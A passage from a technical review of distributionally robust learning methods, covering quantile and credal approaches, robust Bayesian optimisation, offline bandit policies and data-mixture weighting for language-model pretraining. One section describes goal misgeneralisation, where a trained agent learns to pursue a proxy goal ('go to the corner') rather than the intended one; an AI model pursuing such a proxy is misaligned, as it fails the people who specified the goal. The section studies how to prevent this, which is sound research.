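In one experiment, a network had to tell low digits from high ones when the digit's colour was misleading. A red digit was low 80% of the time in one training context, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test context. Shape alone gave the right answer 75% of the time in all three. Test accuracy was 27.9% for ERM, 29.0% for Group DRO and 71.4% for the quantile method, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixes of the training contexts, in which a red digit is low 80% to 90% of the time, so it does not apply to the test context. The quantile method succeeded because equalising the risks favoured shape over colour, but it needed a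 network that ERM had already partly trained. From a random start, it reached only 53.4%. With two training contexts, α has no meaning as a probability.

A larger test used photographs of wild animals, with each camera as a context. Training used 243 cameras, and testing used 48 others.

| Method | Average risk | 90th percentile | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
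| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The learner with α = 0.9 did best at the 90th percentile, as intended, and the one with α = 0.99 had the lowest maximum risk. But α = 0.25 did worse than all the higher values even at the 25th percentile, where it should have done best. The quantile method also beat ERM on average risk, which is what ERM minimises. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were not random draws from the same distribution. In the second case, the results show useful robustness but don't confirm that α is the probability of success.

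On a chemistry dataset with 43,793 test contexts, α = 0.99 reduced the highest risk from 16.0 under ERM to 7.2, while the average rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The 99th percentile fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. A context here contains 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest risk may reflect just a few molecules. (The Group DRO percentiles reported for this dataset duplicate those for the cameras, so they are no use as a comparison.)

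For medicine, Eastwood and colleagues propose choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training a model on them with the desired α, and deploying it in all American hospitals. It should then succeed with a probability of about α. They acknowledge that contexts are rarely independent, since hospitals share funders and service providers. If the 100 hospitals belong to 20 chains that each use the same equipment, the effective sample may be closer to 20. The quantile is also estimated from the training hospitals, so it hasn't been tested on others. To check it, the developers could train on 71 of the hospitals and test the finished model at the other 29.

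### Leaving the choice of caution to the user

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, object to assuming any distribution over contexts. Following the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that this assumption amounts to assuming that training and deployment data have the same distribution. Drawing a context from the assumed distribution, and then an example from that context, defines a single distribution of examples.

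This objection is strong against a learner that minimises average risk, because such a learner needs only the single distribution. It is weaker against a learner that uses quantiles of risk, because these depend on how risk varies between contexts. The practical difficulty remains in both cases, because next year's hospitals will not be chosen at random.

One alternative is to keep a whole set of distributions during training and let the user choose among them. An engineer who trains a diagnostic model may not know where it will be used, but a doctor may know whether the clinic resembles the training hospitals. The model takes an extra input λ between 0 and 1, which the user sets higher to be more cautious. The risk at level λ is the average over the worst 1 − λ share of the training contexts, called the conditional value at risk. With ten contexts, λ = 0 averages all ten, λ = 0.8 averages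 the two worst, and λ = 1 uses only the worst.

One network has to work for every λ. At each step, the algorithm finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients for different values of λ. If this average isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the risk at every λ. Once it reaches zero, no small step can lower the risk at every λ.

Singh and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, training on the four seasons of one year and testing on those of the next. They compared each model with one trained for the user's exact λ. The largest shortfall over all λ was 0.42 for the adjustable model, 0.66 for a model trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average.

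In a test with coloured digits, the adjustable model was 95.8% accurate when colour predicted the class as it did in most training contexts, and 70.3% accurate when the relation was reversed. ERM scored 96.1% and 28.3%. The adjustable model's two scores come from different values of λ, so a user would have to know which situation applied to choose λ. Singh and colleagues name this and the extra computation as limitations. Another limitation is that their set contains only mixes of the observed contexts, so even λ = 1 gives no protection against a new context that is worse than all of them.

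### Inferring a larger set from several training sets

A set can also include distributions that are not mixes of the observed ones. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to construct a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of distributions, from multiple training sets.

One way to allow for unobserved contexts is to fit a distribution to each training set, allow a share ε of the data to come from anywhere, and include all mixtures of the results. With ε = 5%, up to one patient in 20 at a new hospital could be of a kind that no training hospital has seen. The learner has to choose ε, since the data doesn't determine it.

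A second way is to take the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives to each outcome, then divide these values by the largest of them. In an example with four training sets and three outcomes, the highest probabilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the upper limits are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The set contains every distribution whose probabilities stay within these limits. It always includes the fitted distributions, along with others around them.

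A third method sets a lower limit on each outcome's probability, equal to the outcome's smallest positive frequency in any training set. The resulting credal set can exclude a training set's own frequencies. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, one training set contains the values 4, 5 and 6 three times each, and the other contains 5 six times and 6 twice. The lower limit for 4 is 1/3, but the second training set has no 4s, so the credal set excludes its frequencies. The method also gives zero probability to a 7, which appears in neither training set, so it is a poor choice for anyone worried about new contexts.

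Credal learning theory, which is built on these sets, assumes that the new context's distribution belongs to the set. Under that assumption, it bounds the error of a model fitted to labelled examples from the new context. If the model is used under another distribution in the set, the bound rises by the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two members. A diameter of 0.3 adds 30 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. The theory does not guarantee that the set contains the new distribution, and Caprio and colleagues leave the question of how likely this is to future work.

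Another option is to generate contexts artificially. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) treats transformations of the data, such as rotating an image or changing its colours, as contexts, and learns a distribution Π over them together with the model. For losses between 0 and 1, the average risk under another distribution G exceeds the average under Π by at most √(D(G‖Π)/2), where the divergence D is in nats. A divergence of 0.02 therefore adds at most 0.10. The bound is infinite if G includes a transformation to which Π gives zero probability. It also does not cover contexts that none of the transformations can imitate, such as snowy streets when the only transformation is rotating pictures of sunny ones.

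### What unlabelled data from the new context adds

A new hospital often has scans long before it has confirmed diagnoses. These unlabelled scans show how its patients differ from those at other hospitals, but not whether a given scan implies the same diagnosis in both places.

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the new inputs directly and guard against uncertainty about the outcomes. They assume that, for given inputs, the outcome in the new context follows a mixture of its distributions in the source contexts, with unknown weights. They then maximise the worst-case explained variance, the measure that compares a model with one that always predicts zero. The solution is a weighted average of the source contexts' models,

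f(x) = Σ_c q_c·f_c(x),

where the weights q minimise

Σ_c Σ_d q_c·q_d·E[f_c(X)·f_d(X)]

and the expectation is over the new context's inputs. The learner fits one model per source, applies all of them to the unlabelled inputs, averages the products of their predictions and solves a small quadratic problem. The sources don't have to share individual records.

The double sum is the mean square of the combined prediction, so the method chooses the mixture whose predictions have the smallest mean square. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the source models are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The method weights them equally, which cancels x₂, the term on which they disagree, and leaves x₁. If the source models are x₁ and x₂ instead, the weights depend on the variances of x₁ and x₂ in the new inputs. When x₁ has four times the variance of x₂, the weights are 20% on x₁ and 80% on x₂.

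Errors in the fitted models distort these weights. Wang and colleagues estimate the distortion from source examples that were not used to fit the models, reweighted so that their inputs resemble those of the new context. This requires overlap: every source must contain the kinds of inputs found in the new context. For example, data from adult clinics cannot be reweighted to resemble the patients of a children's hospital.

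If users have some idea of the mixture, they can restrict q to a region around their guess. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret is computationally intractable for general convex regions. Regret has a second problem when the region contains all weights whose combined prediction is close to that of the guess. As long as the region does not reach zero weight for any source, the regret solution is the guess itself, so enlarging the region does not make the solution more cautious. Explained variance has neither problem, but it still depends on the choice of zero as the baseline.

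One test of the method used weather to predict the concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air. Five monitoring sites served as sources and seven others as new contexts. In 15 of 16 seasons, the method had the highest worst-case explained variance across the seven new sites, and Group DRO was slightly better in the remaining season. Reweighting the pooled data to match the new site's weather helped little, which suggests that the relation between weather and pollution differed between sites. All 12 sites were in one city, and the models used data from the same season, so the new contexts were probably quite similar to the old ones.

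### Random forests for the worst context

When the learner has no data from the new context, it can still minimise the highest risk among the observed contexts, though this may not carry over to the new one. In December 2025, Freni and colleagues developed a way to do this with random forests. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts one number in each, normally the average outcome. Their preferred version grows the trees in the usual way, then recalculates all the numbers in each tree together to minimise that tree's highest risk across contexts. This recalculation is a convex problem, and they prove that, for fixed regions, the solution converges to the best possible one as the amount of data grows.

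In a simulation with three contexts, this reduced the highest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6. The error on the pooled data rose from 12.8 to 13.7, and training took about one second instead of a tenth of a second. Also choosing the regions by worst-case risk took 39 seconds and hardly improved the result further.

The guarantee covers mixes of the training contexts. If the inputs have the same distribution in every context, it extends to any new context where the average outcome for given inputs is a weighted average of the training contexts' average outcomes for those inputs. For squared error, the noise must also be equal in all contexts. Freni and colleagues show that when the input distributions differ, the model with the lowest worst-case risk is generally not a weighted average of the contexts' separate models. Wang and colleagues' formula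 avoids this problem because it evaluates every source model on the same inputs, those of the new context.

The test on real data used house prices in the 25 largest Californian counties in the 1990 census. Freni and colleagues divided the counties into five regional groups and predicted prices in each group using data from the other 20 counties.

| Held-out group | Highest error, ordinary forest | Highest error, worst-case forest |
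|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 |

The worst-case forest did better than the ordinary forest in four of the five groups, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and clearly worse in the fifth. Group DRO with a neural network did worse than the ordinary forest in all five. In 200 random test sets of five counties, the worst-case forest had the lower maximum error in 126. The reported p-value of 0.0001 overstates the evidence for an advantage, because it assumes the 200 sets are independent although they all come from the same 25 counties. The theorem alone can't explain the improvement, because the held-out counties needn't be mixes of the others.

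### When new contexts do not resemble the old

If the distribution over contexts changes by a total variation distance of τ, the percentile guarantee weakens by at most τ, so a limit that held for 90% of contexts still holds for at least 90% − τ. A hospital network that expects a change of up to five percentage points can test at 59 hospitals instead of 29, which bounds the 95th percentile before the change and therefore the 90th after it. As with the earlier allowances for shift, τ has to come from outside the training data. The guarantee also places no limit on how badly the model does in the remaining contexts.

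Methods that rely on mixtures have no such gradual protection. In the earlier regression example, the best slopes in the two groups were 2 and 0, and minimising worst-case regret gave a slope of 1. If the input has mean zero and variance one in every context, this slope has an excess risk of at most 1 wherever the best slope is between 0 and 2. The excess risk is 16 in a new context with a best slope of 5, and in one with a best slope of −1, the model does worse than always predicting zero. More data from the two original groups would not reduce these errors.

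Even a few labelled examples can reveal the new slope, but unlabelled data can't, since the inputs look the same. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the new context was a mixture of four sources. Estimating the mixture from as few as 20 labelled examples and restricting q to a region around the estimate gave better predictions than allowing every mixture. With 20 or 50 examples, a model trained only on the new labels did much worse than the mixture methods, but with 100 it did better than the version that allowed every mixture. The same labels can also help check the main assumption, that the new context is a mixture of the old ones. This may be false if even the best-fitting mixture predicts the labels much less accurately than the source models predict new data from their own contexts.

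## How do the methods work when a learner must act while contexts keep arriving?

When a learner has to act before it has much data, its choices affect what it learns. Suppose the kiosk owner is new in town and doesn't know how well soup sells. Each morning the owner picks a stock level without knowing the day's weather, and each evening the owner records the day's stock, weather and profit. Whatever stock levels the owner picks, the records show how often it rains, but they show profits only for the levels the owner has tried.

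### Choosing before the context is known

Bayesian optimisation is a common approach to such problems when each trial takes a lot of time or money. In round t, the learner picks an action x_t, a context c_t arrives, and the learner sees the reward f(x_t, c_t) plus random noise. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all past rounds. For each action and context, the model gives an estimated reward and a margin of error. Their sum is an optimistic reward U_t(x, c), which is very likely to be at least as high as the true reward. An ordinary learner takes the action with the highest U_t averaged over contexts, so it picks both actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried.

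Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization*, added an ambiguity set over the contexts. When the learner estimates the mix from its own data, each round has five steps:

1. Compute p̂ from the contexts of all earlier rounds.
2. Put a ball around p̂ with radius ε_t = (2 + √(2·ln(6t²/δ)))/√t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the balls of all rounds contain the true p.
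3. For each action, find the mix in the ball with the lowest average optimistic reward.
4. Take the action for which this lowest average is highest.
5. Record the context and the reward, and update the model.

The learner is thus optimistic about rewards it has not measured and pessimistic about the mix of contexts.

The ball uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that takes account of how similar the contexts are. If k(i, j) is the similarity of contexts i and j, the squared distance between p′ and p̂ is

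Σ_i Σ_j (p′(i) − p̂(i))·k(i, j)·(p′(j) − p̂(j)).

Moving weight from rain to drizzle therefore counts as a smaller change than moving it from rain to sun. The radius is large. If the kiosk owner treats sun and rain as entirely dissimilar and sets δ to 1%, then for the first 24 days the ball contains every possible mix. After 100 days, ten of them rainy, it allows up to 64% rain, compared with 22% for the two-context KL bound. If the guarantee had to hold only for day 100, the limit would fall to 46%.

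Kirschner and colleagues measure robust regret. In each round, this is the gap between the worst-case reward of the chosen action and that of the best action, both over the current ball. With high probability, the total after T rounds is of order

β_T·√(γ_T·T) + B′·√(T·log T).

β_T is the multiplier that sets the margin of error in U_t, γ_T measures how much T observations can reveal about f, and B′ limits how strongly the mix can affect the expected reward. For very smooth functions, γ_T grows only as a power of log T, so the average regret per round falls as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

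The owner presumably cares more about profit under the true mix. Any two mixes in the ball differ in expected reward by at most 2B′·ε_t, so the true regret exceeds the robust regret by at most that amount per round. The regret bound therefore has the same order under the true mix.

This depends on the ball shrinking. If the ball's size is fixed, the bound grows in proportion to T, and Kirschner and colleagues explain why this seems unavoidable. If it never rains, the owner never learns how much soup sells in the rain, and so can't work out the best stock for a ball that includes rainy mixes. The term proportional to T disappears when the learner has a simulator in which it can also choose the context.

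One of their tests used hourly wind-power data. The learner promised an amount of energy for the next hour. It earned 1 per promised unit delivered and 0.1 per extra unit, and paid 5 per missing unit. If the distribution is known, the best promise is one that the wind fails to meet about 15% of the time (0.9/5.9). The robust method had almost no robust regret, but this is nearly true by definition because the method optimises that measure. A rule that guards against the worst single context in a range was too cautious to do well on either revenue or robust regret.

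### Contexts on a continuous scale

Step 3 solves an optimisation problem with one variable per context, and the computation grows with about the cube of the number of contexts. If the context is a continuous quantity, such as temperature or customer demand, the learner would have to replace the continuous scale with a coarse grid.

*Stochastic Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Continuous Context Distribution via Kernel Density Estimation* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid by estimating a continuous density from past contexts. It uses the same bell-curve smoothing that quantile risk minimisation applies to risks. The plain method maximises the average optimistic reward under the estimated density. The robust method takes the worst case over a total-variation ball around that density, and finding this worst case reduces to a problem with two variables.

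The plain and robust methods both have regret bounds of order T^((2+d)/(4+d)), where d is the number of context variables, but the robust bound has extra terms for the radius. To halve the bound on its average regret, the learner needs about 5.7 times as many rounds with one variable and 16 times as many with four. If the bound shrank at a rate of 1/√T, four times as many would be enough. In tests with five random seeds, the robust method did better when the contexts came from a complicated mixture of eight distributions, and the plain method did slightly better on several simpler problems.

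In March 2025, Micheli, Balta and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with Continuous Context*, replaced the search for the worst mix with a penalty. If U_t(x, c) changes by at most L_t(x) per unit of context, no distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε_t of p̂ can lower its average by more than ε_t·L_t(x). The learner therefore picks the action with the highest value of

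average of U_t(x, c) under p̂ − ε_t·L_t(x).

The penalty steers it away from actions whose reward depends steeply on the context.

A Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution must be very large when there are many context variables. But the learner only needs the average of U_t under p̂ to be close to its true average, so Micheli and colleagues bound that difference directly. Similarly, a radius too small to cover p can still guarantee one model's risk. For very smooth functions, the regret under the true distribution is then of order √T up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of context variables. Those factors can be large. With four action and context variables in total, γ_T is of order (log T)⁵, and (ln 100)⁵ is about 2,000, so the bound is not informative for 100 rounds.

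The method needs little computation. On one test function, 100 rounds took 44 seconds with the penalty and about as long without it, compared with 600 seconds for the robust method of Huang and colleagues. When the learner estimated the distribution from its own data, the version without the penalty also performed very well. The penalty helped in a different test, in which the learner had a fixed reference distribution centred on 0.5 while the contexts came from a wider one centred on 0.6. The robust learner accumulated less regret in that test, although both learners' regret kept growing steadily.

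*Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (Ramazyan and Derkach, May 2026) averages four Gaussian processes that make different assumptions about the smoothness of f, and adds a bonus to the reward where the four disagree. The derivation starts from the same Wasserstein penalty but then uses the same L_t for every action, so the penalty does not affect which action is chosen, as in Guo's stock problem. In effect, the method explores differently but has no protection against a wrong mix.

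They give a regret bound of order γ_T·√T and describe earlier MMD methods as having linear bounds, but Kirschner and colleagues' bound is linear only when the ball has a fixed size. Their own bound can also grow linearly or faster. For the roughest of their four models, γ_T grows about as fast as T^(d/(d+3)), where d now counts both action and context variables, so the bound grows at least in proportion to T when d is at least three, as in most of their test problems. The proof also assumes that a ball with a radius proportional to 1/√t contains the true distribution. This assumption generally fails with three or more continuous context variables.

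Their experiments are still the broadest comparison, with nine problems, 200 rounds and ten random seeds.

| Method | Ambiguity set | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ramazyan and Derkach | None in effect | 2.0 |
| Micheli and colleagues, no penalty | None | 2.6 |
| Huang and colleagues, plain | None | 2.9 |
| Micheli and colleagues | Wasserstein ball | 4.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation that ignores contexts | None | 4.8 |
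| Huang and colleagues, robust | Total-variation ball | 5.0 |
| Kirschner and colleagues | MMD ball on a grid | 6.8 |
| Faster approximation of the MMD method | MMD ball on a grid | 8.1 |
| Worst single context in a range | Every mix within the range | 8.9 |

Two pairs of methods in this table differ only in whether they use an ambiguity set. Adding the Wasserstein penalty raised the average final regret on eight of the nine problems, and adding the total-variation ball raised it on all nine. The ensemble's lead over Micheli and colleagues' method without a penalty was not statistically significant (p = 0.91).

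This is weaker evidence against robustness than it looks, because the contexts in every problem came from one fixed distribution and the score was the average reward under it. Sampling error was therefore the only thing to guard against. The evidence for using an ambiguity set comes from the tests with a persistent mismatch.

### Learning a policy from old decisions

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees the context before it acts. It needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every context. In the offline version, it learns the policy from a log of past contexts, actions and rewards collected under a different policy. The log contains rewards only for the actions taken.

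Early robust methods put a single KL ball around the joint distribution of contexts and rewards. In 2022, Mu, Chandak and colleagues showed in *Factored DRO* that this can have no effect on which policy is chosen when rewards are binary, such as whether a person voted. If a policy succeeds with probability V, its worst-case expected reward over the ball depends only on V and increases with V, so the policy that is best without the ball is also best with it.

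Suppose a campaign can send everyone either letter A or letter B. Letter A gets 70% of young people and 20% of older people to vote, while letter B gets 45% of each group to vote. If 70% of people are young, turnout is 55% with A and 45% with B. If the joint distribution of age and voting can shift within a radius of 0.05 nats, worst-case turnout is about 39% with A and 30% with B, so A is still better. If the campaign instead guards only against a change in the age mix, and allows the share of young people to fall to 40%, worst-case turnout is 40% with A and 45% with B, so B becomes the cautious choice.

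Mu and colleagues therefore use two separate sets. The first contains possible reward distributions for each combination of context and action, and the second contains possible mixes of contexts. The user can then allow for a large change in the population and a small change in how people respond to a letter, or the reverse.

The context set matters only if the policy can't choose the best action separately for each context. A campaign that can target people by age would send A to the young and B to the rest, whatever the mix of ages. Mu and colleagues point out that real policies are often less flexible, for instance because users want simple rules or the data lacks a relevant variable.

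*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the data this approach needs. Earlier guarantees for separate sets required the log to contain every action in every context. The new method instead uses pessimistic reward estimates. For each context and action, it computes the worst-case reward over the reward set, subtracts a margin of error that grows as the number of examples falls, and replaces negative results with zero. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case average score over the context set. An action with few examples gets a low score, so the learner avoids it unless the evidence for it is strong.

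Their distances are optimal-transport costs, a generalisation of the Wasserstein distance in which the user sets the cost of turning one context or reward into another. For k contexts, m actions, n logged decisions and rewards between 0 and D, the learned policy's worst-case value falls short of the best possible one by at most about

7.5·D·C·√(ln(4km/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the coverage coefficient:

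C = max_{p′} Σ_c [p′(c)/√p(c)]·Σ_a [π*(a|c)/√π₀(a|c)].

The maximum is over the mixes in the context set, π* is the best robust policy, and π₀ is the policy that produced the log. C is large if an adversary can move a lot of weight to contexts that are rare in the log, or if the log seldom contains the actions that π* takes. The log need not contain actions that π* never takes, because they don't enter the formula. But every context must have a positive probability of appearing in the log.

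For example, suppose there are two actions and two contexts, the contexts have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the set lets 20 percentage points of weight move between them. If π₀ took the best action half the time in both contexts, C is 2.4. If it instead took the best action only 1% of the time in the rare context, C is 10.5, and the learner needs about 19 times as much data for the same guarantee. Even in the easier case, 10,000 decisions guarantee only that the shortfall is at most 43% of the highest possible reward, at 95% confidence.

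Luong and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in general, including its dependence on C. But the constant is 7.5 in the upper bound and about 0.005 in the lower bound. In their simulations, the shortfall closely followed C/√n from about four million decisions on.

In tests on click data from a fashion website, the method had the highest estimated click rate in all three campaigns. Its lead over an earlier method with separate Wasserstein sets was only 0.03 to 0.08 percentage points. The policies were unrestricted, so the context set did not affect them.

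The second, more demanding test used a trial in which 19,435 patients with suspected stroke received one of six combinations of aspirin and heparin. The contexts were four groups defined by age and consciousness, and the researchers held out four countries for testing. They limited average heparin use to 30%, which makes the decisions for the four groups depend on each other, so the context set affects the policy. Under the learned policy, an estimated 43.4% of patients would be alive and independent after six months, compared with 36.3% for the same learner without ambiguity sets. The 90% interval for the difference is 1.2 to 11.5 percentage points.

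The true gain is probably near the lower end. In the trial as a whole, aspirin changed this outcome by little more than one percentage point and heparin made no difference, so a seven-point gain from any policy is unlikely. The reward set also can't explain much of the improvement. With the cost the researchers chose, the worst case lowers every average reward by the same five points unless the reward reaches zero, so it seldom changes the ranking of policies.

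### When a proxy goal works in most training levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Developers often train it in a simulator with many levels, such as mazes with different layouts, and each level is a context. The developers decide how often each level appears in training, but the agent may later face a very different mix of levels.

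*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, published in July 2025, uses the example of a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all training levels, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is usually elsewhere at deployment, the mouse that runs to the corner still navigates skilfully but goes to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and "go to the corner" is the proxy goal.

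The study defines two types of level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal, where return is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

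The first theorem is about training that maximises expected return, the counterpart of ERM. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment but falls more than β·C short on the true goal.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its expected loss is at most α, within the tolerance. At deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze per 1,000, and training comes within 0.01 of the best return. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of deployment mazes and missing it loses more than 0.8, the agent may lose more than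 0.76 on average.

The theorem shows only that such a policy is near-optimal under the training objective. It doesn't model which near-optimal policies training tends to find. Above the threshold, the risk declines gradually. Regret is never negative, so a policy within ε of the best can have an average regret of at most ε/α in the distinguishing levels. With α at 10% and ε at 0.01, this bound is 0.1.

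The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where an adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximises the agent's expected regret and the agent minimises that maximum. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its true expected return at deployment is within ε of the best, for any α, β and C.

The proof relies on the agent seeing which level it is in. One policy can therefore be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in every mix of levels. A mouse that ignored the cheese would exceed this bound, because the adversary would move the cheese away from the corner.

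Minimising regret matters here, as it did with noisy contexts in supervised learning. The study also shows that maximising the worst-case return can produce goal misgeneralisation if some levels have a low return even under the best policy.

A confidence set based on training frequencies would not solve the problem, because it accounts only for sampling error. If 100 of 100,000 training levels are distinguishing, their share is 0.10%, and the 99% set from the two-context KL bound includes shares only up to 0.14%. This is far below the example's tolerance of 0.01, or 1%.

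The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The developers can train in the distinguishing levels. They don't have to know which levels these are or what the proxy goal is, but the simulator must be able to produce them.
- The reward is correct in those levels. If the simulator also rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner, minimising regret would teach the wrong goal.
- Deployment uses only levels from the same set.
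- The agent can see the whole level. If it sees only part, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, and the bound has to allow for it.
- The adversary finds the worst mix. If it falls short, the bound gets worse in proportion.

In practice, the adversary and the agent are both learning, and training may end before either has learned its task well. The study compared two kinds of training in grid worlds similar to the mouse's maze. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution, and it produced agents that pursued the proxy goal when distinguishing levels were rare. Regret-based methods keep changing the training levels to find those where the agent does much worse than it could. They produced more robust agents, but some still pursued the proxy goal, though less often with the more advanced methods. These failures are consistent with the second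 theorem, which applies only to policies whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible, because the methods did not always find such a policy.

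## What happens when these methods train language models?

Developers of language models decide how often each context appears in both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and the contexts are the sources of that text, such as web pages, books, Wikipedia and program code. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions, solve problems and give answers people prefer. The contexts in this stage are groups of users, kinds of prompt, or tasks such as mathematics and coding.

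### In pretraining, the weights are a choice

The share of each source in a text collection depends on what the developers could obtain and what they kept. It doesn't estimate how often that kind of text will come up at deployment, since users' requests are not random draws from the training documents. The developers can also sample the sources in any proportions they like.

Even if the shares were estimates, their sampling error would be negligible. With seven sources and a billion independent documents, Osama and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ bits for the 99% confidence set. No source's share could then differ from its estimate by more than 0.03 percentage points, so the confidence-set method would be nearly the same as ERM.

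Researchers have therefore used robust optimisation in pretraining for another purpose, which is to find source weights that leave no source far behind. An early example is DoReMi, from 2023. It has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model with default source weights.
2. Train a second small model with Group DRO. The adversary raises the weights of sources where this model's loss most exceeds the reference model's.
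3. Average the adversary's weights over all training steps.
4. Train the large model on text sampled with the average weights.

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the objective of step 2 as

min_θ max_w Σ_c w(c)·[L_c(θ) − L_c(reference)],

where L_c is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) in source c. This is excess risk measured against a single reference model, the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues suggest when one extra model per context would take too much compute. The adversary may choose any mix, so there is no radius.

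Only the small model in step 2 is trained robustly, while the large one minimises an ordinary weighted average loss. This makes sense for convex losses, because the adversary's average weights approach the least favourable distribution, and the robust solution also minimises the average loss under that distribution. But neural networks have non-convex losses, and the weights that are least favourable for a small network may not be least favourable for a large one.

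### How stable the weights are

In *CHAMELEON*, Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2025) ran DoReMi on a collection with seven sources, using small models with 82 million parameters. The weights DoReMi assigned to the sources depended heavily on when they stopped the run.

| Training steps | arXiv papers | GitHub code | Common Crawl web pages | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.1% | 21.5% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
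| 2,000 | 17.2% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 9.5% | 24.1% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 0.2% |

The point at which the search stopped affected the final model. Xie and colleagues trained models with 684 million parameters and measured their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Average perplexity over the seven sources was 26.3 with the weights from step 2,000 and 23.3 with those from step 10,000. Equal weights gave 24.2, so stopping the search at step 2,000 led to higher perplexity than skipping it.

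With 1.2 billion parameters, even the later weights did slightly worse than equal ones, at 17.2 against 16.9. They also did not reduce the worst-case excess loss, which is what DoReMi tries to minimize. Compared with the equal-weights model, the DoReMi model's loss was 0.15 nats higher on books and 0.12 higher on arXiv papers. If the equal-weights model is the reference, its own excess loss is zero, so the robust search increased the worst-case excess.

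Xie and colleagues propose a method without an adversary. They average a small model's internal representations of each source and compute how well the other sources can reproduce that average. Sources that resemble the others get more weight in pretraining. The weight of arXiv papers stayed between 7% and 10% from step 1,000 to step 10,000, and average perplexity at 1.2 billion parameters fell to 15.0. The method used a tenth of DoReMi's compute, but it does not protect a source that differs from the others. Wikipedia received 7% of the weight, and its perplexity was 9.0, compared with 8.7 under equal weights.

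### Smoothing and penalising the weights

Yuan and colleagues attribute DoReMi's instability to the fact that pretraining typically uses each document only once. Every step measures the losses on new text, so they fluctuate, and the domain weights fluctuate with them.

The method ByDoRe (July 2026) draws the source weights at each step from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. A small network takes the current loss in each source as input and adjusts this distribution to reduce the language model's loss on validation text. A penalty discourages large departures from the uniform distribution, under which all mixes are equally likely. The final weights are the mean of the adjusted distribution.

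A Dirichlet distribution is also the usual Bayesian prior for unknown context frequencies, but ByDoRe never updates it with counts. The distribution's spread stabilizes the search and doesn't describe uncertainty about deployment. The method also doesn't guard against the worst case. In the experiments, the validation text came from web pages, so the method did nothing to protect performance on sources that have little in common with them. Without the random weights, the search put nearly all the weight on web pages.

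Yuan and colleagues used a model with one million parameters to search for source weights, then trained models with a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. With 17 sources, average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 48.5% for ByDoRe, 47.9% for DoReMi and 45.8% for hand-picked weights. In a harder test with only program code and company emails, the figures were 38.4%, 38.2% and 37.7%. Gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily come from chance differences between training runs. The reduction in compute is much clearer, since the first search used about 1/87 as much as DoReMi's.

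A penalty can also steady the weights without giving up the worst case. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, let the adversary maximise

Σ_c w(c)·R_c(θ) − ν·d(w, equal weights),

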